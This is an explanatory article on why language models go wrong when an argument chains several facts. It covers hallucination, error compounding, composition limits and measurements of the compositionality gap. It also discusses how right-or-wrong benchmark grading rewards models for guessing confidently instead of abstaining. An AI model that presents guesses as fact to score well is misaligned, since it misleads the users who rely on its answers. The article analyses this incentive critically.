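# Why language models lose track of the truth when an argument chains many facts

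## What a model must do to argue from several facts

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of documents to continue text. It answers questions, drafts reports and writes arguments by adding to the text it is given. Current models state most well-known facts correctly and write polished prose on nearly any subject. They are less reliable when an argument needs several facts, which the model must get right, connect properly and keep consistent across paragraphs.

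The model produces its text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. A sampling procedure picks one, the token joins the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this procedure is not to blame for false statements. One can rewrite any probability distribution over whole texts as a series of next-word distributions, so from a purely statistical point of view the word-by-word form matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. It does matter for an argument, because every sentence already on the page, true or false,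 becomes input for every later sentence.

A model can take a fact from memory, meaning the weights fixed in training, or from context, meaning the text in front of it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example of each. The prompt "The capital of Hungary is" draws Budapest from memory, whereas a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final needs a prompt that reports Spain's victory over Argentina to say who won. Memory and context can also conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the fact. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer 24 percent of the time, and larger models did so more often. Rewording the question could shift that share by as much as 95 percentage points within a single model. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, which is small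 for 2026, so the percentages may not hold for the leading systems.

### An argument in six claims

Suppose a publisher asks a model whether it can legally publish its own edition of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in London and New York in 2026 without buying a licence. A sound answer would go like this.

1. George Orwell wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
2. Orwell died in January 1950.
3. British copyright in a novel lasts for seventy years from the end of the year in which the author died.
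4. British copyright in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* therefore ended with the year 2020.
5. American copyright in the novel lasts until the end of 2044.
6. The publisher therefore needs no licence in London but does need one in New York.

Each line is a claim, the smallest statement in an answer that someone can judge true or false on its own. Claim 4 depends on claims 1, 2 and 3, and claim 6 depends on claims 4 and 5.

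A hop is one fact that the model must look up or recall on the way to an answer. "In what year did the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* die?" takes two hops in sequence, from the novel to Orwell and from Orwell to 1950. Orwell, who links the two facts but isn't named in the question, is the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. If the prompt first states who sang the song and who his mother is, the model only has to combine the two facts. Otherwise, it must also recall both from memory.

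A model uses written reasoning, or chain of thought, when it writes out claims 1 to 5 before committing to claim 6. The two-hop prompt in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) requires the model to name the bridge entity first (the spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber) and then take the next hop (the mother of Justin Bieber is Pattie Mallette). Writing the bridge entity down moves it from memory into context, where the model can use it to produce later tokens. If the publisher asks only for a yes or no for each city, the model answers immediately and has to combine the facts inside the network, which papers call latent reasoning.

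### Hallucination and truth-tracking

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the word's meaning has changed. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries applied it to anything the document did not support, even if it was true, and the term later came to include errors about the world at large. So an answer may contradict the world or the text that the user supplied, and it may do one without the other. Liu and colleagues give the example of a prompt which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is correct about the world but is a hallucination relative to the prompt.

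Their remedy is to make evaluators declare in advance what counts as the reference and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and an answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The common usage is broader and also covers unsupported claims. Contradictions of the supplied text are usually called intrinsic hallucinations. The meaning of "extrinsic" is less settled. Kalai and colleagues apply it to contradictions of the training data or of external reality, while *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, ties it to the training data and criticizes surveys that conflate hallucination with factuality.

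Marking claims true or false does not account for luck. The philosopher Robert Nozick wanted a theory of knowledge that accounted for it. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), abridged from his 1981 book, he argues that knowing something requires more than a true belief. It also requires that the person would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. A belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth". In one of Nozick's cases, a driver sees a real barn in a district full of papier-mâché copies. The driver's belief is true, but it does not track the truth because a copy would have produced the same belief.

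This idea applies equally well to assertions, so we don't need to settle whether language models have beliefs. An assertion tracks the truth when it would change if the facts were different. We can test this by changing one premise and checking whether the conclusion changes. For example, we can ask the model to suppose that Orwell died in January 1960. Claim 4 should then give 2030, and claim 6 should be that a licence is needed in both cities. If the model still concludes that the London edition needs no licence, it has not derived that conclusion from the premises it was given.

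The test also needs a change that should make no difference. Moving Orwell's death to 1951 shifts claim 4 by a year and should leave claim 6 unchanged. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same pairing to mathematics problems. One variant edits a number, which changes the right answer, and another only rewords the problem, so the answer should stay the same. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) traces possible failures to the training data, which consist of factual cases. Outcomes under an altered premise are by definition unobserved, so training fits only the factual part of the problem.

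A model that fails this test has not always reasoned badly, since it may have reverted to the memorised date instead of using the altered one in context, as many models did with the false capitals. A pass shows that the conclusion depends on the premises, but not that the premises depend on the facts. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", which could come from a calibrated instrument or from a text-only model that produced it because such numbers fit the genre. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but checks on the instrument can expose an error, and nothing comparable constrains the model. (Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, to mean patterned support that helps make representations accurate.) Memorised history lies somewhere between these cases. If Orwell had died in 1960,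 the training documents would have contained that date and the model would probably have reproduced it, but a change in copyright law after training cannot affect the answer through those documents.

Nozick's conditions also allow a person to know one thing, know that it implies another, and still not know the second. Jonathan Wolff's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), reports the main objection, that the same conditions allow someone to know "p and q" without knowing q, which many critics regard as absurd. This is a serious problem for a definition of knowledge, but much less of one for a test of assertions. It means only that one has to test the conclusion itself, because its reliability can't be inferred from the premises.

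### Four faults in the same argument

The copyright argument can fail in four ways, all of which people tend to call "hallucination." Claims 1 and 3 are the same in every version below.

| | Sound | Missing fact | Facts not combined | Early error carried forward | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 2: Orwell died in January … | 1950 | 1950 | 1950 | 1960 | 1950 |
| Claim 4: British copyright ends with … | 2020 | 2020 | 2019 | 2030 | 2020 |
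| Claim 5: American copyright ends with … | 2044 | (absent) | 2044 | 2044 | 2039 |
| Claim 6: licence needed in 2026 for … | New York | neither city | New York | both cities | New York |

**Missing fact.** The model does not produce the American term, and the answer goes straight from the British date to the conclusion that the publisher needs no licence. The fact may be absent from the weights, or it may be stored there but not recalled. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two cases in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually reproduce it when given the text that preceded it in the source. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk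 club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without written reasoning. Across the 13 models, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. For facts like these, a gap in a strong model's argument is therefore more likely to be a failure of recall than of storage. Wikipedia is a favourable case, however, because developers are likely to prioritise it in training.

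**Facts not combined.** Here the model would give the author, the date of death and the British rule correctly if asked for each one separately. Yet claim 4 gives the year as 2019, the result of adding seventy years to the date of publication, 1949, instead of to the year of Orwell's death. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated this fault by training a small network from scratch on invented facts. The network learned the single facts but stayed near chance on two-hop questions whose second fact had never served as a second hop in training. The usual measure of this fault is the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets a combined question wrong although it answers each part correctly.

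**Early error carried forward.** Claim 2 gives a wrong date, and all the arithmetic after it is correct. Claims 4 and 6 are false because they follow from that error, a pattern called error propagation, or snowballing. A model asked to suppose that Orwell died in 1960 should write exactly this answer, so the ability that lets a model pass the premise test also exposes it to its own false premises. Counting false claims would also rank this answer the worst of the four, since it has three and the others have one each, although a single mistake accounts for all three.

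**A model may guess when it should abstain.** Abstention means saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts an answer that points out a problem in the question. In the copyright case, the model has learned the American date only weakly but writes 2039. It should have cleared the London edition and expressed uncertainty about New York. A model that lacks a fact can avoid this fault by acknowledging the gap. A guess is still a fault if it happens to be true, as 2044 would be if the model picked it from several equally likely dates.

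Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame the way most tests are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

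All the faulty versions read as well as the sound one. They keep its order, connectives and even tone, and the version with the missing fact shows no sign that anything was left out. Checking only the conclusion does not help much either, since two of the four faulty answers reach the right verdict on both cities. Errors in real answers can be just as hard to spot. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a plausible title in the right general field, with a university and a year. One was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", supposedly from Harvard in 2005. None had the correct title or year. Models learn style more easily than facts, because a style recurs throughout a genre, while a particular date may appear in only a few documents.

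### How studies separate the faults

Because the wording reveals so little, researchers have to design studies that separate the faults. Mathematical theory can isolate the carried error by assuming an error rate for each claim and working out how the rates multiply along a chain. Asking a model each part of a question separately, and then the whole question, identifies facts that it has but does not combine. Training a model on invented facts gives firmer control, because the experimenter knows exactly what the model has seen and can check that it learned each fact. With large commercial models, the closest alternative is to supply the relevant documents, so that the facts are in context and any remaining failure is in finding, using or joining them.

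Checking a long answer claim by claim locates the first false statement and what follows it, which helps distinguish one error carried forward from several independent ones. These checks alone cannot show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to retrieve it. Scoring that penalises wrong answers more than "I don't know" reveals guessing. Studies of style do not isolate any of the four faults, but they can measure whether polish predicts accuracy. Records of models in use include all four faults and their real consequences, but usually contain too little information about what the model had stored to identify which fault occurred.

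## What theory predicts about long chains of facts

### Multiplying error rates

If each of the n steps in an argument is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole argument is right with probability pⁿ. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would therefore get a whole twenty-step argument right only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To get the whole argument right 90 percent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time.

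The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who counts tokens instead of steps. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) writes that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concludes that models that write token by token are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. He repeated this in September 2025, as PPC Land reported in *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. If e is 1 percent, a hundred-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and a thousand-token answer about 1 in 23,000. Current models often write correct answers of that length, so either e is far below 1 percent or the formula does not describe them.

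Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. LeCun himself concedes in an interview with Lex Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

When errors are not independent, a model can complete long arguments more or less often than independent errors would predict. A model that is always right on half of its topics and right 90 percent of the time per step on the other half would average 95 percent accuracy per step. It would complete 56 percent of twenty-step arguments without error, more than if its errors were independent, because its mistakes would be concentrated in arguments about unfamiliar topics. Dependence between errors can also lower the success rate. *A Quantitative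 Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) used repetitive tasks with one right answer at each position. Accuracy over the whole output collapsed at lengths of roughly 10 to 300, and more steeply than independent errors would produce. The models could attend to 100,000 tokens or more, so running out of context was not the main cause. The study explains the collapse with a model in which errors at different positions are linked, but that model was fitted to the pattern, not derived from the network's design.

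Error propagation is also a form of dependence, but it doesn't change pⁿ, the chance that a chain has no errors, because it begins only after the first error. It does increase the number of false claims. In a chain of twenty steps, each 95 percent accurate, independent errors make one claim false on average. If every claim after the first error is also false, the average is nearly eight.

The formula also assumes that every error makes the final answer wrong. If a model dates Orwell's death to 1951, for example, the publisher still gets the right answer for both cities. LeCun's definition can exclude such harmless errors, since e covers only tokens that lead out of the set of correct answers. But e is then much harder to measure than an ordinary error rate.

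Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a reply on this point. They split an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a remainder that grammar and the earlier text largely settle. If a is the error rate for key tokens and b the much lower rate for the rest, the chance of a correct answer is about

(1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

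In one measurement, about 9 percent of tokens depended on distant text. At that rate, a thousand-token answer has about 90 such tokens. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the rest are always right, the whole answer has about a 40 percent chance of being correct.

Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k grows more slowly than n, or stops growing, in which case extra length would reduce accuracy only slightly. The 9 percent figure does not support this, because a steady share means that k grows in proportion to n. Accuracy then still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arguments from facts are an especially unfavourable case because each new claim adds key tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework a synthesis, not a derivation, and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

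In practice, the most important assumption is that nothing catches errors. Suppose each step fails 5 percent of the time and a check repairs 80 percent of the failures. Then 1 percent of steps remain wrong, and the twenty-step chain succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82 instead of 0.36. The check must also leave correct steps alone, because spoiling one in a hundred would lower that probability to 0.67. Proof-checking software, which now verifies long AI-written proofs, does this well for formal mathematics. But a claim about American copyright has to be checked against a document or another recollection.

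A comment under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model reasoning in writing may put down a wrong answer and then correct it, so that the probability of error falls as the text gets longer. A single case of this shows that errors don't always accumulate, but it doesn't show how often models correct their mistakes.

Another method is to sample several answers and take the most common one. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. Voting works when mistakes vary between attempts, as slips in reasoning tend to, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so a vote among them would not have found the right one, although the disagreement was a good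 reason to abstain.

A model can fail a long problem at the first step, before any errors accumulate. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a model that has to find a path through a graph from a starting point with d branches. During training, the model predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens as input. After this training, it chooses the first branch with accuracy 1/d, no better than chance, so it usually fails there regardless of the path's length. Backtracking may repair errors that build up along the way, but the paper argues that no such remedy applied after training can fix the failure at the first branch.

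### Unseen facts and rewarded guesses

The multiplication takes the error rate per step as given. Kalai and colleagues try to explain why that rate is above zero even when the training data contain no errors. They compare generating valid statements with the easier task of recognising them.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training data contain only valid ones. Now set up a classification test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. If G is the probability that the model generates an error and C is the share of test items that it misclassifies, then

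G ≥ 2C − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error labelled valid has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that mislabels a tenth of the errors must generate those errors more than a tenth of the time. A valid text labelled invalid has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so these texts together make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. If they make up more than that in the training distribution, the model has shifted the excess probability either to errors or to texts above the threshold, and δ covers the second case. Adding the results for the two kinds of misclassification gives the bound. The bound has a factor of 2 because valid texts and errors each make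 up half the test.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, tends to make the gap δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ.

Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training data never give a person's birthday, no classifier can do much better than a coin toss. C is then close to one half, so the bound puts G close to 1.

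Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method of Alan Turing's. The share of items in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data occur once, about 20 percent of birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are missing from the data, and a pretrained model should get at least about that many wrong. The facts seen once serve only to estimate how many are missing, and the theorem does not imply that the model misremembers them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gives a related bound that does not include prompts or abstention.

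The full theorem subtracts three corrections from the 20 percent. The first is δ, the second is a small term that depends on the number of possible wrong answers, and the third is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Even if δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8 percent for a million examples and 18 percent for a hundred million.

The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts, such as the date of Orwell's death. It does not apply to the date his British copyright ends, which follows from other facts by addition. The estimate based on facts seen once also covers only facts missing from the training data. It leaves out facts that models have stored but cannot recall, although Calderon and colleagues found that even strong models often fail in this way. It also does not reflect the degree of error in long answers. Kalai and colleagues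 count a biography with one false date the same as one with twenty, though they accept that a graded measure would be more natural.

They reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A system that has a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, though it is not calibrated in the way that pretraining encourages. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is inevitable. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question i to be different from model i's answer, so every model is wrong at least once. They also claim that every model is wrong infinitely often, but the printed proof assigns question k to model k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it shows only one failure per model. A different assignment would fix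 the proof.

The larger problem is that this construction counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, though abstaining is not usually considered a hallucination. The construction also defines the truth specifically so that the models get it wrong, so it proves that they fail on some questions but not that anyone would ask those questions. Mohsin and colleagues give a more natural example, undecidable problems such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, but a model can decline to answer those too.

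The other half of Kalai and colleagues' paper covers what happens after pretraining, when developers turn the model into an assistant and test it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which gives models an incentive to guess. Access to a search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

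They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 3 (the paper prints 2, which is a slip), and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9.

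When an answer chains several claims, this rule has to be applied to the argument as a whole. Suppose a model has 0.9 confidence in each step of a ten-step argument, and the threshold is 0.75. Every step clears the threshold, but if the steps are independent, confidence in the whole argument is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and presenting it would lose 1.6 points on average. A model that checked each claim separately would assert all ten, and at least one would be wrong about two times in three. For the whole argument to clear the threshold, the model would need about 0.97 confidence in each step. Otherwise it should state the parts it can support and say that the conclusion is uncertain. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the full argument still earns 0.35 points on average, so training for such tests favors presenting it anyway.

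The proposal also depends on models having usable estimates of their own confidence. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and they note that later training can make calibration worse. Their argument about grading shows the best strategy for a test-taker, but it doesn't establish how strongly benchmark scores shape the training of any particular model, or how much changing the scoring would reduce hallucination.

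### Limits on composing functions

A model may also fail to combine facts even when they are all in its prompt. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) study a prompt that lists the mother of each person in a group, then lists the mothers' professions, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The prompt describes two functions, g ("mother of") and f ("profession of"), and the answer is f(g(John)).

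The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, processes text in layers. In each layer, several attention heads compute for every token a weighted average of information from other tokens. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer cannot answer every question of this kind correctly if

H(d + 1)b < n log₂ n

where n is the number of entries in each list, H is the number of heads, d is the number of values that each head produces and b is the number of bits per value.

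The proof replaces the layer with three people. Xavier has the question, Grace has the list of mothers and Faye has the list of professions. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't communicate with each other. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so her message has to cover the whole list. With n possible professions for each of n mothers, there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to tell them all apart. If Faye sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't know which profession is right where they differ. Each head in an attention layer computes an average, so Faye's list contributes only a sum of d values and one normalising value per head. With H heads and b bits per value, her message is limited to H(d + 1)b bits.

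A layer with 96 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value reaches the limit at a list of about 14,000 entries. With twice as many entries, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18 percent on random lists and questions. This minimum rises toward one third as the lists grow but never exceeds it.

Peng and colleagues point out that g plays almost no part in the proof of their theorem, although they present it under the heading "The Impossibility of Composition". The same reasoning covers a single lookup, such as "where was Einstein born?" after a long list of birthplaces, provided that the answer has to appear at the last token. A single layer must compress the list before it can use the question to find the right entry. Two layers can avoid this problem, because the first can find Helen and the second can use her name to find the profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge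 that the bound does not carry over to models with several layers, and large language models have dozens.

*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the result to state-space models, a rival design, by proving a similar one-layer bound, so the problem is not specific to attention. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats each layer as one round of messages and proves that a task with many compositions in a row is hard for a transformer with L layers. Adding layers therefore allows more hops, but any fixed number of layers still limits how many are possible.

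Peng and colleagues also have an argument that covers transformers with any fixed number of layers. The working memory such a transformer needs to process a prompt of N tokens grows only with log N. If L ≠ NL, a widely accepted conjecture about memory, is true, no such transformer can reliably decide, for prompts of every length, whether some chain of permitted one-step derivations leads from given premises to a given conclusion. The theorem doesn't specify how long a prompt must be before failures begin, and it applies only to chains deeper than about log N. Arguments like the copyright example are only a few steps deep, so they are well outside its scope.

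### What written reasoning adds and what it costs

These limits on fixed depth apply to a model that answers immediately. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results for this case place transformers within a class of problems called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the input.

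When a transformer reasons in writing, each new token becomes input for another pass through its layers, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. The usual proofs have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with the written tokens recording the machine's state and memory. If the reasoning can be any length, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that transformers with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. According to the same summary, Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial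 Problems* (2024) that written steps let a constant-depth transformer solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

The benefit comes from the additional sequential steps, whether or not they are written in words. Looped transformers run their internal values through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that they can perform every deterministic computation that written reasoning can, in the same number of rounds.

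Written steps can help a model compute an answer from information already in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Written reasoning can also help a model recall a stored fact, but the model can't use it to derive an arbitrary fact that was never in the training data.

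Peng and colleagues prove that one layer needs more written steps as the number of hops grows, on the order of √(n/(Hdb)) for a list of n entries. But with the constant in their proof and the layer described above, the theorem requires about ten written steps for a ten-hop chain only once the list has some 200 billion entries, far more than any real prompt contains. Results about what a transformer can express also show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, as with the model that never learned to choose the first branch of its path.

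Writing out the steps also brings back the multiplication, because each step is another opportunity for error. Five steps at 95 percent accuracy succeed together 77 percent of the time, so writing them out helps only if the model would do worse than that by answering at once. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, analyse this problem while allowing for some recovery. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step, and let c be the highest probability that a chain which has gone wrong returns to the correct value at the next step. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

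sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers chains that were right and stay right, and the second covers chains that were wrong and recover. As n grows, the upper bound on accuracy approaches c/(c + ε). The bound for a 5 percent error rate is as follows.

| Recovery chance per step (c) | Limit after 20 steps | Limit after 100 steps | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 0 |
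| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that accuracy collapses on long problems, but this follows only if c is much smaller than ε. They defend that assumption by arguing that a wrong intermediate value would lead to the right result only by chance. This is reasonable for a model that never rereads its work, but c could be much larger for a model that rereads and corrects it, and the same inequality would then allow high accuracy at any length.

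Dziri and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell towards zero on larger problems. GPT-3 became nearly perfect at the problem sizes they trained it on but failed on larger ones. The theory does not easily account for the results on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size absent from that training, where 82.3 percent of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of the products. If so, the answers did not depend on the written steps, and an error in those steps was often harmless.

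The theorems here cannot determine how large these effects are in a given model, because that depends on the error rate, how errors cluster and how often the model catches them. All three vary with the subject and have to be measured. The predictions are very sensitive to these quantities. If accuracy per step rises from 95 to 99.5 percent, the predicted success rate for a twenty-step argument rises from 36 to 90 percent.

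## Combining known facts without written reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a model can combine two stored facts is to ask for each one separately, then ask a question that requires both and have the model answer without writing out its reasoning. If it gets each fact right but the combined question wrong, it either failed to recall a fact while answering that question or failed to connect the two.

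### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, such as what the telephone calling code is for Frida Kahlo's birthplace. When a model had answered both parts correctly, it still got the combined question wrong about 40 percent of the time, with similar rates for small and large models. Larger models answered more of the combined questions correctly, but they improved faster on the single facts, so the gap did not narrow.

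Measurements on later models suggest that the gap narrows with scale, although *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) still cites this result as evidence that it does not. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) built 18 tasks that require a model to apply two functions in order, such as going from a book to its author and from the author to a birth year. On four of these tasks, the gap fell from 72 percent in Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39 percent with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74 percent at 1 billion parameters to 49 percent at 32 billion. The gains shrank as the models grew, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned 405 billion version. Only two of the four tasks involve facts about the world, so these percentages do not measure factual recall alone. The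 other two are arithmetic and translating a word's opposite into Spanish.

Papers define the gap in two ways, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Press and colleagues divided the failures by the number of questions whose parts the model had answered correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick calculate the results above the same way, but their text defines the gap as a share of all questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for two small models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. The table gives the two-hop counts and the gap under each definition.

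| | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parts right, whole right | 233 | 609 |
| Parts right, whole wrong | 298 | 420 |
| At least one part wrong, whole wrong | 562 | 301 |
| Gap as a share of questions with both parts right | 56% | 41% |
| Gap as a share of all questions counted | 27% | 32% |

Llama 3 combines facts better than GPT-J by the first definition and worse by the second. The second definition in effect penalises a model for having more facts, because a model can only fail to combine facts that it has, and one that had none would have a gap of zero. The counts leave out questions that a model got right despite missing a part, but including them would hardly change the result.

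The first definition is the better measure of the fault, but it scores each model only on questions whose parts that model knows, so the set of questions differs between models. A larger model knows more obscure facts, which may be harder to combine. The gap could therefore stay at 40 percent across a family of models even if each larger model did better on any fixed set of questions.

### Shortcuts

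A model can answer the whole question correctly without combining any facts. Many documents mention both the song "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model could complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" from that association, without ever identifying John Lennon. Researchers call this a shortcut. A shortcut could also answer the question of when the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* died, since accounts of the novel often mention that Orwell died soon after it appeared. A model that relies on a shortcut would fail the premise test, because the association would still lead it to Yoko Ono if the prompt supposed that somebody else recorded "Imagine".

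Researchers can catch shortcuts by deleting part of the question. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) generated 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They also gave each model two shortened versions of every question. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", these were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model still produced Yoko Ono, they discarded the question for that model. This removed between 10 and 14 percent of the questions.

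In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) searched public training corpora and excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing a common response. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A document about Johansson is unlikely to mention the host country, so a model has to combine her birth year, 1984, with the fact that the United States hosted the Games that year.

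The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models combined the facts more than 80 percent of the time when it was a country, but only about 6 percent of the time when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. Two leading models of the time scored 8.4 and 7.6 percent on the whole test, so most of the questions must have been of the difficult kinds, and a different mix would have given a very different average. With written reasoning, the success rate reached 92.8 percent.

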